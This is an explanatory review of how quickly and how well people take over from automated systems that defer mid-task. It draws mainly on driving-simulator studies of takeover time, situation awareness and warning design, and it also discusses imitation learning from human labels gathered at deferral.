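# Cost and reliability of human takeover after an automated system defers mid-task

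## What happens when an automated system hands a task back partway

Many automated systems can do most of a job, but a person has to finish it when they reach something they cannot handle. A *deferral* is the system's decision to stop and hand over control, and a *takeover* is the person's resumption of the task. Researchers have studied takeovers since the 1970s, first in aircraft and industrial plants and more recently in cars. Takeovers now also occur with software that writes, and with systems that learn by copying a person and ask that person for help when they get stuck.

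Takeovers are hard because the person starts in the middle of the task. An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish, and the *prefix* is the part already complete when the person takes over. The person has to choose the next step without having chosen the steps in the prefix, and may not know what those steps were.

### A car and a letter

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator experiment in which a car drives itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while the driver works on a tablet. The experimenters have told the driver that the system is flawless and needs no watching unless it signals for help. A vehicle in front blocks the view. When that vehicle swerves into the middle lane, a crash appears straight ahead that the automation cannot handle, so it defers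 to the driver.

The *takeover request*, the signal for the person to take over, was a tone and an icon on the instrument panel. After it, half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck and half had 7, or roughly 170 and 230 metres of road at that speed. The interval between the request and the point where the system can no longer cope is called the *time budget*.

The driver then has to look up from the tablet to the road and put their hands on the wheel. They must choose whether to brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which depends on whether another vehicle is coming up from behind, where the windscreen gives no view. Gold and colleagues counted the driver's first action as deliberate at 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake-pedal travel, and drivers reached one of these thresholds on average two to four seconds after the tone.

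In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish "sufficient" control, which begins when the person is physically able to drive, from "full" control, which begins when the person understands the whole scene. Most studies measure takeover time only up to sufficient control. The simulator drivers show why this matters. Only a minority looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, and the middle lane happened to be empty.

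In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman asks a program trained on her old correspondence to answer a cousin who wants to borrow money. It writes three warm paragraphs about the cousin's photographs, the children and a leaking roof, then reaches the point where it must agree or refuse. Her old letters give little guidance, and the program rates a promise and an apology as almost equally likely, so it stops. The takeover request is a highlighted gap in the letter and a notification on her phone. To reorient, she reads the three paragraphs and perhaps the cousin's letter, which she had only skimmed. Her first action is to type a sentence. She may gain settled control later, but that requires knowing where the whole letter is heading and being willing to cut what the program wrote. She can type the sentence without reaching that point, much as a driver can change lanes without looking.

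Unlike the driver, the letter-writer faces no immediate danger, and the text doesn't change while she reads, so she can take as long as she is willing to. But she has more prefix to absorb. The driver needs the present positions and speeds of a few vehicles, and how the car came to be in the right-hand lane hardly matters. The letter-writer has to work with every word already on the page. A bare refusal seems harsh after three affectionate paragraphs, whereas on her own she might have refused in the second line and been affectionate afterwards. The *reorientation cost* is the time and effort a person spends understanding the prefix before acting usefully. The driver spends seconds on this, and the writer spends minutes reading.

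### Losing track by not acting

Both people lack *situation awareness* when the request arrives. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1995, and *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) builds on it. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The driver has to perceive a wreck ahead and a van in the mirror, comprehend that the lane is blocked and the van is faster, and project that the van will be alongside in two seconds. Projection depends on the other two levels, so a person in a hurry cannot skip them. In the letter, the equivalent of projection is guessing how the cousin will take the next line.

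People who do a task themselves stay aware of much of what is happening just by doing it. A driver who is steering glances near and far, moves the wheel, feels the car respond, and uses all of this to predict what the traffic and the road will do next. When the automation steers, the driver gets less feedback through the hands and body and has less reason to look. Merat and colleagues report that as automation increases, drivers look less at the road and more at other tasks.

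This is usually called the *out-of-the-loop* problem, probably after the control loops of engineering. Merat and colleagues found the phrase in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and proposed definitions because researchers had used it loosely since then. In their definitions, a person in the loop controls the vehicle and monitors the situation, a person on the loop only monitors, and a person out of the loop is not monitoring, whether or not they control the vehicle. They treat these states as regions on a continuum, which seems right for someone who monitors intermittently, such as by looking up from a tablet every half minute.

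People who hand control to an automated system can lose understanding of the task even if they keep watching. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this on a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that reaches decisions from stored expert knowledge) helped people and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people's awareness depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only watches a decision can see that it looks fine and retain nothing, because they don't have to work out the reasons for it as they would if they were making it.

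It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary driving. Merat and colleagues, who included researchers from several carmakers, wrote in 2019 that people often asserted the harm to drivers without concrete evidence, and that the findings from aviation still needed checking on real roads. The motorway experiment is consistent with the aviation findings. Drivers who took over from the automation reached peak accelerations two to three times those of a comparison group who had driven the same stretch by hand, which means they braked harder and swerved more sharply. But the experiment involved only 41 people in a simulator, and those in the automated car were also using a tablet, so the difference reflects inattention as much as automation.

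### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about takeovers comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which predates all the work on cars. It deals mainly with process plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that a designer who distrusts operators automates everything possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions.

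Automation removes the practice operators need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. After taking over, that person cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience.

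The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately after a deferral has no such time and must act on minimal information. The overall argument is that a takeover requires an operator who is more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite.

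Bainbridge thought it close to hopeless to rely on the operator to keep watch. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for a drift holds the readings steady until the drift is beyond correction.

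Bainbridge allowed for exceptions. The machine should just stop if stopping is simple and has no serious consequences, as with the letter, but a car that halts abruptly at 120 km/h endangers the people behind it. Frequent alarms also keep operators in practice, which led her to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

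She reasoned from other people's studies and from plant experience and ran no experiment of her own, but her paper has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Her point about the loss of skill applies least clearly to the letter, because it depends on how many letters the woman still writes herself.

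### Levels 2 and 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out numbered versions of this arrangement for cars. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

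So level 2 needs a driver on the loop, and Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring apply to it. Level 3 lets the driver leave the loop and then needs the driver back at short notice. The levels describe the role that the design expects of the driver, as SAE International points out, so they don't show whether the driver can perform it. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still classed as the driver.

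Carmakers disagree about whether level 3 is worth having. BMW is dropping its eyes-off system from the updated 7 Series because there is too little profitable demand, and S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its own. General Motors plans eyes-off motorway driving for 2028 but rejects the level 3 label. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that do not, and says GM intends to skip it, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Some takeovers would remain, since early reports on the GM system had a person taking over at off-ramps, though the car can predict these. In China, a mandatory standard that the government plans to bring into force in July 2027 requires level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, as 蔺 (2026) reported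 in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*.

### Learning from the person who takes over

A takeover also leaves a record of what the person did, and developers may want to train on it. In *imitation learning*, the branch of machine learning that builds a system by copying someone's behaviour, the person is the *demonstrator* and the system is the *imitator*. The imitator should copy the demonstrator's *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The rule uses probabilities because people do not do the same thing every time. Suppose the letter-writer, faced with the same request on many different days, would refuse seven times in ten. A faithful imitator would refuse at the same rate. Always refusing would match her most likely answer but not her policy.

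In the simplest version, the demonstrator completes many episodes alone. The developers store each history with the action that followed it, called a *label*, and train the imitator until its probabilities fit this data. This takes a lot of the demonstrator's time, most of it spent on steps the imitator could already manage. Another version saves time by letting the imitator act alone and sending the demonstrator a *query*, a request to choose the next action, only when the imitator is uncertain. Each answer is added to the data as another label.

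The gap in the letter is a query, a deferral that can last for a single action, whereas the motorway takeover lasts until the driver switches the automation back on. In the data, a label from a query can look exactly like one from an episode that the woman wrote alone. It may not mean the same thing, because she chose it after a prefix she did not write. Any formal model of an imitator that queries therefore needs an assumption about whether the prefix changes her choice.

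### What a designer has to find out

No single figure describes how long a person needs to take over, since a driver can turn the wheel well before knowing what is in the next lane. Averages can also mislead because, as Wintersberger and colleagues point out, safety may depend on the slowest drivers, or on some high percentile. A warning timed for the typical driver gives slower drivers too little time.

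Having more time to take over does not determine how much the system's partial work influences what the person does next. The letter-writer can read the three paragraphs twice, understand them perfectly, and still write a softer answer than she would have written on a blank page, and she may even agree to lend the money. A driver given a longer warning can at least choose freely among the available manoeuvres, but the car's lane and speed have already limited which ones are available.

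Drivers' actions just after a takeover are useful training data, but they don't represent normal driving. In the simulator, two of the drivers with the 5-second budget swerved onto the hard shoulder, and drivers in general braked more when they had less time. A system trained on those actions as if they were normal driving would learn the reactions of someone who has just looked up from a tablet. Discarding them would also be a loss, because the system defers in situations its training doesn't cover, where it most needs examples of what a person would do.

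## Measuring how long a person needs to take over

Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, or from the hazard's appearance in experiments that give no request, until the driver has taken over. Researchers agree on the starting point but differ on what counts as having taken over. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers on level 3 cars. Thirty of them measured the time until the driver switched the automation off, and 25 measured the time until the first manoeuvre.

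Studies differ even on what counts as the first manoeuvre, so two laboratories could test the same person correctly and report different takeover times. The most common threshold is Gold and colleagues' 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake-pedal travel. But Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from a quarter of a degree to 10 degrees, and one study that counted 0.036 per cent of pedal travel. A hand landing on the wheel might turn it by a quarter of a degree, whereas a driver who has turned it by 10 degrees at motorway speed is already changing lanes.

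### From the first glance to steady driving

Cao and colleagues divide a takeover into three stages. During *orientation*, the driver notices the request and turns from the tablet to the road, before deciding what to do. During *initialization*, the driver chooses a response and makes the first deliberate steering or braking input. During *action execution*, the driver completes the manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Only three of the 71 papers timed the end of a lane change, so the usual takeover time leaves out most of the driving.

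*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath for the German insurers' accident research body, best illustrates how much the endpoint matters. The researchers timed several events in the same takeovers. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator and divided them into four groups. One group drove by hand and heard a warning wherever the others got a takeover request. A second group watched the road while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. A third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and the fourth used one to play Tetris, which the researchers picked because people find it hard to stop playing. An eye tracker followed each driver's gaze, and cameras filmed their hands and feet.

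The times below are for the Tetris players.

| Event | What counted | 90% had done it after |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road | First glance at the middle of the car's own lane | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel | At least one hand gripping it | 6–7 s |
| Feet on the pedals | A foot touching the accelerator or brake | 6–7 s |
| Automation off | Pulling a lever, or any pressure on the brake | 7–8 s |
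| Checking the surroundings | First glance at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The takeover time for these drivers could be 3 seconds or 15, depending on which row of the table is used. Many had not yet looked in a mirror by the time most had switched the automation off.

For the last row, the extra delay compared with manual driving is a better measure of the automation's effect than the full 15 seconds. Kuehn and colleagues report that these checks came up to 5 seconds later than those of people who had been driving by hand, which means that the slower manual drivers also went 7 seconds or more without a check. They were not necessarily negligent. Someone who has been driving may have looked in the mirror just before the warning and have no reason to look again, so a late first glance is more worrying in someone who had been playing Tetris.

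Ninety per cent of the drivers who had only been watching the road were holding the wheel after about 2.5 seconds, much sooner than the Tetris players. The Tetris players spent some of their extra time putting the tablet down, and Kuehn and colleagues think a design could save that time.

Older simulator research by Merat and colleagues and by Desmond and colleagues suggests that drivers may need 20 or even 40 seconds after a takeover to regain fully steady control of the car.

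### What 129 studies add up to

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis on the subject. It pools results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, giving 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The overall mean of 2.72 seconds combines very different tasks and depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run, so it is not a measure of how long a person needs. The experiment with the slowest average gave people a 60-second countdown. One of the fastest, with an average of 0.87 seconds, required people to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

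Comparisons within experiments are more useful because the researchers changed one thing and held the rest constant. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Listening and memory tasks had no clear effect. The delay seems to come largely from moving the arms. In a separate experiment, Zhang's group found that moving from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Surrounding traffic added about half a second. Starting with closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies had tested this.

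Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, which is surprising because reactions slow with age and some of these experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times largely reflect motivation. An older driver may react more slowly but be more eager to take over, or may have been less absorbed in the other task. Motivation would also explain their finding that people take longer when the time budget is longer. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the driving controls.

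Measured takeover time depends partly on how quickly the person chooses to act. In an emergency, it is close to the shortest time they can manage, though their driving may suffer. Without an emergency, it includes time they did not strictly need, so times measured in the two situations are not interchangeable.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers because almost everyone else had studied urgent ones. Their 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, sometimes with a distracting task, and were asked to take over in ordinary motorway traffic. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Eriksson and Stanton objected to the habit of designing around the mean or median, and argued that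 designers should accommodate the whole range. That seems right, but a designer cannot tell from the range alone whether the slowest driver needed 25.7 seconds or was in no hurry.

A larger British experiment produced nearly the same range. In the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people took over in simulators at two universities after reading, eating, doing puzzles or using a phone. They were told to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe, and had up to 30 seconds. Average times for each activity were mostly between 3 and 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds.

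Some takeovers in that experiment were quick because people started driving before putting aside what they were doing, with a pen still in one hand or a film still playing. At University College London, where any touch of the wheel or pedals counted as a takeover, only 12 per cent of those playing Tetris on a handheld phone stopped completely and put it away. At Loughborough University, where drivers had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, 83 per cent did. The simulators and samples also differed, so the spoken declaration may not fully explain the difference, but having to declare themselves ready plausibly made people finish one task before starting the next. If so, the choice of endpoint affects how people take over as well as the time measured.

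### How long it takes to see the scene again

None of these timings directly measures what the driver has understood. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested this without having anyone drive. They showed 34 people animated clips from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip the screen went black, and the viewer reconstructed the final moment by placing the other cars on a plan of the road and marking whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

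Different parts of the picture arrived at different times:

- Viewers could put cars in roughly the right lanes after 3 seconds, and longer clips made no further difference.
- They got better at judging how many cars there were up to about 7 seconds.
- They got better at placing the cars along the road up to about 12 seconds.
- They were still getting better at judging relative speeds between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip.

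The order makes sense, because a person has to find a car and then watch it move to judge its speed. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Viewers divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors for the first few seconds, then looked in the mirrors less often.

Before changing lanes, a driver most needs to know how fast the other cars are going, because predicting where they will be depends on it. But the 20-second figure probably overstates how long it takes to judge speed in the most dangerous cases. The other cars in the clips travelled within 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) of the viewer's own speed. A van closing at 50 km/h would be obvious much sooner. The viewers were also all aged 20 to 31 and had nothing to do except look.

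Later papers have often reduced this to one number. Lu, Happee and de Winter, for instance, wrote in 2020 that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In the clips, 7 seconds was enough to count the cars. In another simulator experiment, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues gave drivers control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, a place where a danger might be hidden. Those taking over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving throughout.

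Knowing where everything is does not guarantee a good decision. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) describes a follow-up in which 32 people watched similar clips, some with a car ahead slowing to a standstill in their own lane, and then chose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and doing nothing. After 9 seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the dangerous scenes, even though they did not have to put down a tablet or take hold of a wheel.

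Asking people whether they have had enough time cannot replace testing them. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, viewers' judgments of whether the time was sufficient did not correlate significantly with how well they rebuilt the scene.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Researchers also measure *takeover quality*, meaning how safely and smoothly the person drives once in control, because a fast takeover can still be dangerous. For example, a driver who brakes hard half a second after the tone may cause a pile-up. Cao and colleagues sort measures of takeover quality into five groups: the margin to other objects, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking.

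The most common measure of margin is *time to collision*, the distance to an obstacle divided by the car's closing speed. A car 100 metres from a wreck at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Experimenters usually report the lowest value before the car is clear of the danger. For lane position they mostly report the standard deviation, which measures how much the car wanders from side to side. Peak acceleration and deceleration show how close the driver came to the limit of the tyres' grip. Some experiments simply count crashes.

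These measures need to be compared with manual driving, because any driver may have to brake hard in an emergency. In the German insurers' experiment, Kuehn and colleagues found that people who had taken over from the automation braked for a hazard as promptly as manual drivers and left as much distance to the car in front. The most distracted drivers drove a little more slowly after taking over. Crashes and near-crashes occurred to a similar extent in both groups. These results are much better than those of Gold and colleagues, who recorded violent manoeuvres when drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to take over. One likely reason is that the automation in the insurers' simulator kept driving safely after the request and could brake to a stop by itself, so drivers were under less pressure to act immediately.

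*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the speed and quality of a takeover depend on the same things. In a simulator, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers, and 466 of the takeovers were usable. Each request to take over came 7 seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead, while the driver was doing a memory task with a moving blue box. Liang and colleagues timed how long drivers took to look at the road, to press the button that restored manual control, and to make their first conscious steering or braking movement. The first two reactions were close to reflexes. They called the time to the third "takeover time".

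They then tried to predict each measure from the driver's age, experience and style, and checked whether adding either situation awareness or *spare capacity* (the driver's ability to do the task minus its demands) improved the predictions. They estimated both from questionnaires and eye movements.

Awareness reduced the prediction error for the reflexes by about 9 per cent for the button press and 10 per cent for the glance at the road, while spare capacity gave no significant improvement for either. For the considered reaction, spare capacity reduced the error by 12 per cent and awareness by 6 per cent, but awareness added no significant improvement once the model included spare capacity. In terms of takeover quality, drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply, and awareness made no significant difference to any of these. Neither factor helped to predict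 the minimum time to collision.

If so, a driver-monitoring system that detects whether someone is alert can predict how fast they will press a button, but is much less able to predict how well they will then drive. The argument is weaker, however, because Liang and colleagues asked drivers about their capacity and the demands of the task after each takeover. A driver who had just swerved badly would have good reason to say that the task had been hard. Bad takeovers may therefore have influenced the questionnaire answers, which would explain some of the apparent effect of spare capacity on takeover quality.

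Their mirror data also make mirror checks harder to interpret as a sign of awareness. The drivers who braked hardest tended to look at the side mirrors late, and then more often and for longer in total. Total mirror time alone does not distinguish an early glance from a long search. Drivers who spent little time on the mirrors were also more satisfied with their performance, so satisfaction scores are a poor guide to whether drivers checked the next lane.

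### Why the mean misleads

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, since they can't fall below zero but a few people take very long. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time tend to have more variation between drivers. Across 397 experimental conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

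An invented but realistic case shows how much this matters. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that they follow a *lognormal distribution*, which means that the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. The bell curve has a standard deviation σ and a mean μ, which follow from the two figures:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

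μ = ln 3 − σ² / 2 ≈ 0.987

The time within which a given share of drivers has taken over is exp(μ + zσ), where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off that share of a bell curve. For 99 per cent of drivers z is 2.326, and for 99.9 per cent it is 3.090:

99th percentile = exp(0.987 + 2.326 × 0.472) ≈ 8 seconds

99.9th percentile = exp(0.987 + 3.090 × 0.472) ≈ 11.5 seconds

Half of these drivers take over within 2.7 seconds, but one in a hundred needs more than 8. With a time budget of 7 seconds, which is more than twice the mean, about one takeover in 47 would come too late. Someone who assumed that the times themselves followed a bell curve would put the 99th percentile at 6.5 seconds and think 7 seconds was enough.

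Suppose that a more absorbing task doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, to 6 and 3 seconds. Every percentile doubles too, so the 99th rises from 8 seconds to 16. If a designer allowed only 3 more seconds, to match the rise in the mean, a driver at the 99th percentile would still be 5 seconds short.

The invented case assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution. Zhang and colleagues showed that this distribution fits the averages of studies better than a bell curve does, but that does not prove it fits individual drivers. They also found that in the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. The ratio in the invented case is 1.118, which gives the assumption some support.

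Real groups can be more spread out than this one. In the Department for Transport experiment, people reading a magazine at University College London took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.39. A lognormal curve with those figures has a 99th percentile of about 17 seconds, and about 6 per cent of its takeovers last longer than 10 seconds, the time that United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping give the driver. Even that curve may not fit well, because the times for many activities had two or three separate peaks. Perhaps some people dropped what they were holding and others put it away carefully. A curve with one peak cannot describe both behaviours, so it is best to plot the times and check for separate peaks.

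Small experiments rarely include the slowest drivers. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. If each takes over once, the chance that at least one of them is among the slowest 1 per cent of drivers is about 18 per cent. The insurers' 90 per cent figures are more informative than a mean, but with 60 people in four groups, they too may depend on a few slow individuals. No fitted curve covers a driver who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such extreme cases may be the ones that cause accidents.

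### What the experiments leave out

The slowest drivers are often missing from the data. Someone who never responds has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues note that studies leave such people out of the average, which makes it too low. In the insurers' experiment, the automation stopped the car after 10 seconds without a takeover, and this happened with some drivers. An experimenter can count those drivers as slower than the limit and report percentiles instead of the mean, which is undefined when some drivers have no takeover time. If 4 per cent never respond, the 90th percentile can still be calculated.

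People in experiments also know that a request is coming. Kuehn and colleagues told drivers that the car would detect every situation it could not handle, and it did. The drives lasted about five minutes. In the other experiments the request came even sooner, after 2 to 4 minutes for the Department for Transport and within a minute for Liang and colleagues and for Eriksson and Stanton. These waits are too short for people to get bored or fall asleep. Kuehn and colleagues mention early results from a second study, with longer drives and some sleep-deprived drivers, in which people without another task could not stay alert.

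Most participants also take over several times, and they get faster with practice. In the meta-analysis, the second takeover was about 1 second faster than the first, a large difference when the average is under 3 seconds. If an experiment averages nine takeovers per person, most of its data come from people who have just practiced. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is more like a participant on the first trial, and slower still if the request comes as a surprise.

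Nearly all the figures come from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. It is hard to guess whether simulator times are too long or too short. People who know the crash is not real may feel less urgency and take longer, but expecting a request and practicing repeatedly make them faster. Kuehn and colleagues cite more recent work in which simulator times correlate well with times in real vehicles. This means that whatever slows people down in a simulator probably also slows them down on the road, but the number of seconds could still differ, and a designer has to build a specific number into the car.

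## Setting the warning time and telling the person what is going on

A designer who knows roughly how long drivers take to regain control still has to decide how early to warn them, what signal to use, what information to include, and what the car should do if the driver doesn't respond. The timing is hard to set because drivers take longer when they have more time.

### How early to ask

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. In one experiment it covers, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four time budgets at 60 km/h. The budget minus the average takeover time is the time drivers had left to brake or steer.

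| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s | 16 m |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s | 67 m |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s | 126 m |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s | 199 m |

A car that brakes gently from 60 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 46 metres to stop. If the road ahead is blocked, the average driver given 3 seconds of warning has 16 metres left when they act, and must brake very hard or swerve. With 7 seconds of warning, the driver has room to stop gently. Drivers given 7 seconds waited almost a second longer before acting, probably because they looked around first, but still had three more seconds left than the drivers given 3 seconds.

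Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 51 studies, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. Each extra second of time budget was associated with a takeover time about 1.8 per cent longer, or only 0.05 seconds on a typical 2.7 seconds. Shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Emergencies make drivers both respond faster and brake and swerve harder, so this doesn't mean that reacting slowly makes people drive better.

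A simulator experiment with 27 people tested how short the warning can be. They rode in a car that drove itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) towards a curve where roadworks had closed a lane and the lane markings were missing. A voice announced "Emergency, automation off" 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the lane closure, and the driver had control from that instant. Three of the nine people given 2 seconds hit the pylons, while nobody given 5 or 8 seconds did.

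Liang and colleagues cite this experiment as support for a 5-second budget, but the support seems weak. The drivers had no other task and were mostly watching the road already. Each group also had only nine people. If one driver in four would fail with 5 seconds, all nine would still succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Drivers also reported more comfort with 8 seconds of warning than with 5, averaging 8.7 and 5.2 on a 10-point scale, compared with 3.2 for 2 seconds.

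Staying in the lane also doesn't show that a driver has noticed what might go wrong. In another experiment, fifty people played a game on a tablet during a drive of about 45 minutes, and the car signalled them to take over as it approached each of eight latent hazards. One group had 4 seconds before they had to drive and the other had 6. An eye tracker showed that the 4-second group looked at 29 per cent of the hazards on average, and the 6-second group at 47 per cent, still less than half. None of the hazards turned into an actual danger, so a driver who missed all eight could have appeared to take over well.

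Liang and colleagues argue that a time budget can also be too long, and that results plotted against the budget would form an upside-down U. They drew this curve from their reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. The rising half is well supported, but the evidence for the falling half is mostly about annoyance: safety levels off, takeovers become inefficient, and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. That could become dangerous if drivers learned to ignore requests. However, older people in one reviewed experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

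The car's sensors probably limit the warning time for an unexpected problem to well below what the driver would tolerate. At 120 km/h, a 10-second warning requires the car to recognise the problem from 333 metres away. A motorway exit is on the map, so the designer can choose how much notice the car gives.

Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to set the time budget for each situation by predicting the driver's takeover time in the current conditions and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the experiments they tabulated, takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the budgets researchers recommended left a further 6 seconds. Li and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit they had set.

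The prediction is the weak part of this plan. If the car predicts the average takeover time and the driver is unusually slow, the extra delay shortens the buffer. In the invented group of drivers with a mean of 3 seconds, one in a hundred needs more than 8 seconds, so adding 6 seconds to the mean leaves that driver less than 1 second to manoeuvre. Giving the same driver Li and colleagues' 4-second buffer requires a time budget of 12 seconds.

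Researchers disagree on the direction of some effects that a prediction would rely on. Sekadakis and Yannis associate heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found longer ones. Zhang and colleagues are more likely to be right about the effect of traffic itself, because an experiment that varies only the traffic avoids many of the differences between studies. In one such experiment, Körber and colleagues (2016) found that young drivers without another task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy.

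### What the driver sees, hears and feels

Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when they can hear or feel the request than when they can only see it. Someone watching a film may not be looking at the dashboard. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested every combination of visual signal, sound and vibration, and Liang and colleagues tabulate the results. Drivers watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds on average with a visual signal alone, 2.23 with sound alone and 1.97 with both. Adding vibration to both reduced this only to 1.95. The standard deviation was about a second in each case, so the choice of channel mattered less than the differences between drives and drivers.

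The signal that gets the fastest response may not produce the best driving. In another simulator comparison, drivers responded about as quickly to sound with vibration as to sound with a visual signal, but they braked harder after the vibration, perhaps because they knew something was wrong but not what it was.

Average times can also hide a display's most important effect, which is whether the driver notices the request at all. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared a head-up display, which shows the warning on the windscreen in the driver's line of sight, with a tablet mounted 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. In a simulator, 29 people typed city names or searched for shapes on a second tablet until a warning appeared 7 seconds before a collision.

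Drivers missed 15 of the 116 warnings on the tablet but only 3 of the 116 on the head-up display. When they did respond, they took 2.78 seconds on average with the tablet and 2.59 with the head-up display, a difference too small for most designers to spend money on. The difference grew from 0.19 seconds to 0.62 when Gomaa and colleagues counted each miss as the full 7 seconds. They also sorted the drivers into two groups by where they looked, and one group of 15 accounted for 14 of the 18 misses.

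Gomaa and colleagues hoped to develop takeover requests that adapt to what the driver is doing. Their second experiment gave 37 people time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, this time without a hazard. The type of activity did not significantly change how quickly people took over in either experiment. Gomaa and colleagues concluded that a car should instead set the time budget by the complexity of the surroundings, but they did not build or test such a system.

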